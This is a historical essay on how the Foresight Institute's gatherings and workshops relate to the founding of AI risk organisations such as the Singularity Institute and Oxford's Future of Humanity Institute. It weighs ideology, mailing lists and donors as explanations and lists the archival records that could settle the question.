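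Foresight's most substantial meeting with AI risk organisations in this period was an invitation-only workshop in San Francisco on 10 August 2017. It covered when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive and what governments should do about it. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) lists 22 participants. Twelve came from AI risk organisations, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and four people from the Future of Humanity Institute. Three others worked at Google Brain or OpenAI.

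Their estimates of when AGI would arrive ranged from zero to eighty years, partly because they disagreed about what would count as AGI. Many gave substantial weight to dates less than 25 years away, and they took 5 to 10 years seriously. They thought AGI would probably begin as a "seed" that rewrote its own code, the design Yudkowsky had proposed in 1998. They were also wary of their own agreement, because in a small community one person's guess can spread as rumour until people mistake it for several independent opinions.

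The participants discussed reasons both to hurry and to delay. One argument for hurrying was that computers will be more powerful later, so an AGI built then could improve itself more abruptly and leave people less time to react. Another was that each year carries some risk as long as anybody might build and release a dangerous AGI. A limited AI system that prevented a hostile takeover would replace that yearly risk with a single risk when its makers switched it on.

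Some invented numbers show how this works. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, the risk over twenty years of waiting is

$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 0.33.$$

Switching on the limited system at once would then be safer even if it had a 20 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe itself. But the comparison assumes that nobody uses the twenty years to make AI safer. If safety work cut the yearly risk to 1 per cent, the total risk of waiting would be about 18 per cent, so waiting would be safer.

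The group also considered how rival countries could keep an agreement to slow down. One proposal used smart contracts, which Nick Szabo had been due to discuss at the May 2000 Gathering. A government could arrange for its own secrets to be published automatically if it broke the agreement, which would remove the incentive to cheat. But a software fault or a hacker could trigger the penalty when nobody had cheated.

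Most participants wanted such meetings more often. Foresight held another in 2018, on coordination between the great powers, which led to a ten-author report in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2018). Two of the authors, Stuart Armstrong and Jeffrey Ding, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and a third, Jessica Cussins, worked at the Future of Life Institute. These two reports, both from workshops for invited specialists, are the clearest written results of Foresight's contact with AI risk organisations.

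Allison Duettmann, who wrote the first report and led the second, also chaired the Vision Weekend, according to *Foresight Visions, Part 1* (Bowermaster, 2017). The event had returned by December 2017. That year's panels included "Artificial Intelligence Timelines: Safety First", alongside others on blockchains, longevity and the brain. The Foresight Institute publicly listed twelve speakers, none of them from an AI risk organisation, but the list was incomplete. On the Sunday, participants could apply to lead their own off-the-record strategy sessions.

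The 2018 Vision Weekend began with its private part on Saturday 1 December, when members worked in small groups, as planned, on tracks that included AI. The panels followed on Sunday. The Foresight Institute later published recordings of Sunday's sessions and a five-minute summary of Saturday, when most of the work had taken place in private. For the November 2019 weekend, the institute invited its "favorite organizations" as advisers and chose the theme "Under the Radar".

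No known hire, grant or research project at an AI risk organisation began at a Vision Weekend between 2007 and 2019, but others may have, because the sessions most likely to lead to one were private. In a 2023 notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as possible, elte named Armstrong, Sandberg and Tallinn among Foresight's past collaborators, but did not say what they had worked on or where they had met. One collaboration with a known date, Armstrong's part in the 2018 report, came from the strategy meeting.

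By 2025, AI was the theme of the weekend's whole first day, with 300 people expected and speakers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend USA 2025* (2025). The institute's *Vision Weekend United Kingdom* announced the first British edition for 2026, a three-day event in London on the technologies that will shape the coming decades.

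## How historians and participants explain the origins of AI risk organisations

Foresight's meetings get little credit in most accounts of how the first AI risk organisations began. Critics and participants usually point to a shared ideology, a few mailing lists or a few rich donors. These explanations are partly compatible, because people who share an outlook can find each other by email and still need donors to fund their work.

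### A shared ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer the broadest explanation. In a 2024 paper they described the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, examines what motivates companies to build artificial general intelligence. Gebru and Torres trace many of the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They set out to explain the race to build AI, but they also discuss the people who warn about it because they think both groups grew out of the same ideas.

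Torres traces the origins of the TESCREAL movements in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, writing that "everything else is downstream from Extropianism". Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both took part in the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky then founded rationalism, a movement for clearer thinking that formed around his essays, and effective altruism emerged from it. Members of those two movements developed longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Torres counts someone as part of the TESCREAL bundle only if they believe that people ought to create a new "posthuman" species. People who want to pause AI research until it is safe and people who want to speed it up can equally meet this criterion. Torres also quotes the astrophysicist Adam Becker, who calls a similar outlook the "ideology of technological salvation".

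Foresight is missing from this genealogy, although it is older than the Extropian movement. Torres wrote in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) that the seven ideologies appeared over the past three and a half decades, roughly in the order of the letters. That puts the start at about 1988, two years after Drexler published *Engines of Creation* and founded Foresight with Peterson. The Extropians list later recommended two of Drexler's books to newcomers, so Extropianism drew partly on his work. Nanotechnology has no letter in the acronym, yet in January 2000 Yudkowsky's main reason for wanting AI quickly was fear of a war fought with nanotechnology. This supports giving more credit to Drexler's book, which people could read anywhere, but it is not evidence about the influence of Foresight's weekend gatherings.

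A shared ideology also explains little about when the organisations were founded. Yudkowsky's beliefs about the Singularity hardly changed in the six months it took him to find the people and money for an institute. People who shared an outlook also disagreed about what to do, as Brian Atkins found at the May 2000 Gathering.

Globaia, which has published a digest of the 2024 paper, cautions that people associated with these ideologies do not all hold every view in the bundle, and that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to it. The writer Ozy Brennan is more sceptical, and in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* describes the beliefs as "loosely connected" and asks whether the label is informative. The label is useful for tracing where many of the ideas came from, but much less useful for explaining why three particular people founded an institute in July 2000.

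### The mailing lists

Nick Bostrom, a participant, published *A History of Transhumanist Thought* in 2005, the year he founded the Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote that people interested in cryonics, life extension or space colonies had formed many separate groups in the 1970s and 1980s, often with little contact between them. He credited the Extropy Institute with bringing them together. The Extropy Institute ran conferences, "but perhaps most important was the extropians mailing list". Bostrom thought that the quality of the posts varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best discussions were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

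Bostrom introduced Foresight as a nanotechnology organisation and did not include its weekend Gatherings among the things that brought transhumanists together. He knew about them, having given a talk at one in 2001. But he had spent much of the 1990s in Sweden and Britain, where anyone with an internet connection could read the list but attending a Gathering meant a transatlantic flight. A member who lived in Palo Alto might have included the Gatherings.

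*A double feature on the Extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the Extropians still influence much of online intellectual culture, especially among rationalists and effective altruists. It names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Drexler and Minsky as prominent members. All five also had some connection with Foresight, so the list would equally support a claim about Foresight's influence.

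Such comparisons also favour the mailing lists because their records survive. A reader commenting on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a LessWrong post about early ideas on AI risk, announced a public copy of the Extropians archive from 1996 to 2003. Historians can read thousands of its messages, but only a handful of people wrote about the off-the-record Gathering of May 2000. On this evidence, the lists would look more important than the gatherings even if both had mattered equally.

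### The donors

Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders of AI safety work between 2000 and 2012. In *What is TESCREALism?*, the journalist David Morris describes public discussion of AI's "existential risk" as "substantially Peter Thiel-funded".

This description is fair for the Singularity Institute around 2010, when Thiel provided more than a third of its income, but it fits the institute's beginning and later period badly. The Atkinses paid for the institute's start in 2000, and Thiel's first known support came more than five years later. According to Timelines, he appears to have stopped giving to AI safety after 2015. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the former Singularity Institute $3.75 million, fifteen times Thiel's gift of around 2010.

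Which organisations survived depended on funding, but identifying a donor does not explain how the donor found the cause. The Atkinses' gifts are also evidence for the influence of the mailing lists, since both Atkinses were subscribers. How Thiel came to the institute is unknown.

### Foresight as a model

Yudkowsky once considered Foresight a model to copy. On 1 September 1999, sixteen days before he first mentioned his plan to the Singularitarian list, he asked the Extropians how Foresight, the Extropy Institute "or any similar organizations" had started. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked who the founders were, how large the first group was, where the early money came from, what the volunteers did and when each organisation became a non-profit, and he requested the text of their charters. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he wrote, but he warned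 readers not to take it as a promise.

The message is good evidence that he was thinking about Foresight when he was working out how to set up an institute. It is also evidence that he did not have close ties to Foresight at the time, because someone who knew Peterson or Drexler well could have asked them.

Anders Sandberg replied the next day with the history of the Swedish transhumanist association. It had begun as a mailing list and became a formal non-profit in 1996. Volunteers did most of the work, which kept costs down but slowed progress, so the Swedes were setting up a small for-profit think tank alongside it. In his plan of January 2000, Yudkowsky was also wary of relying on volunteers, though he could have reached that view without the Swedish example.

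Research on the present AI safety field does not treat meetings like Foresight's as especially important. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) examines how the community maintains itself through web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Foresight had tried forecasting and prizes by the end of the 1990s, with its idea futures market and its nanotechnology prizes. Hanson may connect Foresight to the later field's forecasting, since he worked on Foresight's market and later wrote alongside Yudkowsky. But the resemblance does not show that anyone learned these methods at Foresight, because scientists have offered prizes for centuries and people who care about future technology have an obvious reason to forecast it.

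### Why overlap proves so little

Most arguments for the influence of the mailing lists or the meetings rely on the same people turning up in several places, but selection could also explain this overlap. Someone who expects machines to surpass humans within a few decades is likely to look for others who agree, and may join a mailing list, attend a Gathering and give money to an institute, all for that reason. The same people would then do all three even if none of these activities led to another.

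A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 people out of a million professionals care deeply about these subjects. One in five of them joins a mailing list, and one in ten attends a Gathering, whether or not they are on the list. Nobody else joins or attends. The list then has 200 subscribers and the Gathering has 100 guests, with 20 people in both groups. A subscriber has a 10 per cent chance of attending, compared with 0.01 per cent for the average professional. Subscribers are therefore a thousand times as likely to attend as the average professional, even though joining the list did not affect anyone's decision to go.

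It would be better to compare subscribers who were equally interested beforehand. If those who attended a Gathering later gave or worked more than those who didn't, the meeting might be the reason. But the Gatherings were expensive, so the people who paid to attend were probably richer or keener than those who didn't, and richer or keener people are also more likely to donate.

The best cases to study are people whose attendance depended partly on luck. For example, another subscriber paid for Damien Broderick's flight in May 2000. A historian who found a few dozen such people could compare them with equally keen subscribers who weren't as lucky, to see what each group did next.

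### What meeting in person can add

Meetings could still matter even though selection makes their influence hard to prove. A donor might be persuaded by an argument on a mailing list, but would also have to decide whether the people making it could manage staff, handle money honestly and finish what they started. Holden Karnofsky doubted the Singularity Institute's team even where he accepted the institute's premises, and Tallinn questioned people in person before he donated.

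On 30 October 1997, Bostrom told the Extropians list that he was due to meet the British philosopher David Pearce that Sunday to plan a transhumanist association for Britain. The two founded the World Transhumanist Association early the following year. Bostrom's message mentions only a planned meeting, and they may already have agreed on most of the plan by email. Still, they evidently thought it was worth discussing face to face, and they arranged the meeting themselves, without a conference or a fee.

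Torres gives a much larger example in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, claiming that the Singularity Summit enabled the AI company DeepMind to get its initial funding from Thiel. If that is right, a public meeting led to one of the most important investments in the history of AI. But the Summit was the Singularity Institute's event, and the money went to a company trying to build general AI.

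The most promising case for Foresight's influence is Brian Atkins's funding of the Singularity Institute. Atkins apparently already knew Yudkowsky from the Extropians list, but the Gathering may have been decisive if he agreed to fund the institute after they both attended it in Palo Alto in May 2000. It mattered much less if he had already agreed in March.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The surviving accounts of how Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was founded mostly concern people and money at Oxford. The institute is a useful test of Foresight's influence because Bostrom had spoken at Foresight before he founded the institute in 2005, and Drexler later worked at the institute. Both facts would also fit an account in which Foresight's circle produced it.

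According to the journalist Tom Ough, Bostrom had a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty by 2003. Ough's chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), based partly on interviews with Bostrom and Sandberg, credits Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, with the key tip. Savulescu told Bostrom that James Martin, a wealthy computing entrepreneur, was planning to pay for research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

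Staff at the institute liked to tell a story about how Bostrom won Martin over. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* places it at a single dinner where the two sat next to each other. Ough's later book is more careful, as Bostrom had by then told him that there was no one turning point and that he could no longer remember which dinner was which. Martin died in 2013, so the story is second-hand.

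In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for a few people at the new institute for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated", because he provided the first money and spoke up for the institute when he visited Oxford. The institute shared offices with an existing centre for practical ethics, which gave it a natural ally inside the university.

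Neither Sandberg nor Ough mentions Foresight in describing how the institute began. Sandberg admits that his history is neither unbiased nor complete, so he could have left out a minor contribution. Bostrom had come across Martin before the tip, but Ough does not say where. Martin, a futurist who wrote more than a hundred books, could have met him at many kinds of events, and there is no evidence that it was at a Gathering.

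Bostrom's first colleagues fit the mailing-list explanation better. He and Sandberg were both Swedes and Extropians, and Sandberg had contributed to the World Transhumanist Association's founding documents while he was a neuroscience student in Sweden, so the two had worked together for years before the institute existed. Sandberg interviewed at Oxford in July 2005 and started work the following January. Knowing Bostrom was not enough to get him the job, since Oxford still made him explain his neuroscience to a panel from the philosophy faculty.

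Drexler's appointment at the Future of Humanity Institute is the most obvious connection with Foresight, but it is hard to date. Ough calls him "another early hire", while a photograph in Sandberg's history shows him at one of the Future of Humanity Institute's seminars in May 2012, seven years after it was founded. Ough accurately introduces him as an engineer, futurist and Extropian, but readers who know Drexler only as an Extropian will attribute the connection to the Extropian mailing list, when it could just as well have come from Foresight.

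The institute did not begin as an AI risk organisation either. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Private money was scarce, so the staff took on some less relevant research for the income. They had talked about the dangers of AI for years, but according to Sandberg these became a main subject only after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

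Foresight may have contributed to the ideas behind this work. Bostrom was writing about existential risks by 2001, and that April he presented his account of how things could go horribly wrong to a Foresight audience that had thought about dangerous technology since the 1980s. Their questions may have improved the paper he published the following year. Foresight gave him an early audience, but he had already chosen the subject by 1998, when he argued on the Extropians list that a superintelligence could end up with values nobody intended.

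Shared beliefs help explain why Bostrom and Sandberg wanted an institute like the Future of Humanity Institute, and their online contacts help explain why they worked together. James Martin's gift explains why it opened in Oxford in 2005. Institutional support is also a good explanation, but that support came from Oxford University, which could offer salaries, offices and academic standing on a scale that Foresight could not.

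### Records that would decide the matter

Foresight's registration and check-in lists would be the best place to start, because they would show whether Thiel came in September 2000, whether Bostrom came that May, and which of the Singularity Institute's early donors had been to a Gathering before their first gift. The lists cannot show who talked to whom, but they could rule out some stories. For example, if Thiel never checked in that September, he cannot have heard Yudkowsky speak there.

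Letters and private emails could establish the order of events, especially those between Yudkowsky and the Atkinses from January to July 2000. A message sent before 19 May that promised the money would greatly weaken the case for the Gathering's influence, while one from the following week that mentioned a conversation in Palo Alto would strengthen it. For the Oxford institute, the equivalent papers are Bostrom's application to the development office and any earlier correspondence with Martin.

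The Singularity Institute's donor files should contain the date of each gift and perhaps the reason for it. A historian could use them to check whether first gifts from Foresight members cluster in the weeks after a Gathering. The April 2001 weekend would be a poor test, because the institute had only just gained tax-exempt status and many supporters may have been waiting for that before giving. May 2003 would be better, because Yudkowsky was on the programme and the institute's tax status did not change. Both organisations would have to open files that donors expected to stay private, though an independent researcher could compare the names and publish only the totals.

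Interviews are the only way to recover most conversations, and memories are already fading, as Bostrom's uncertainty about the dinners shows. An interviewer should ask people when they first heard of each other before mentioning Foresight, to avoid suggesting the answer. Peterson, who welcomed newcomers and later advised the Singularity Institute, probably saw more introductions than anyone else. Thiel could say whether he stayed for Yudkowsky's talk.
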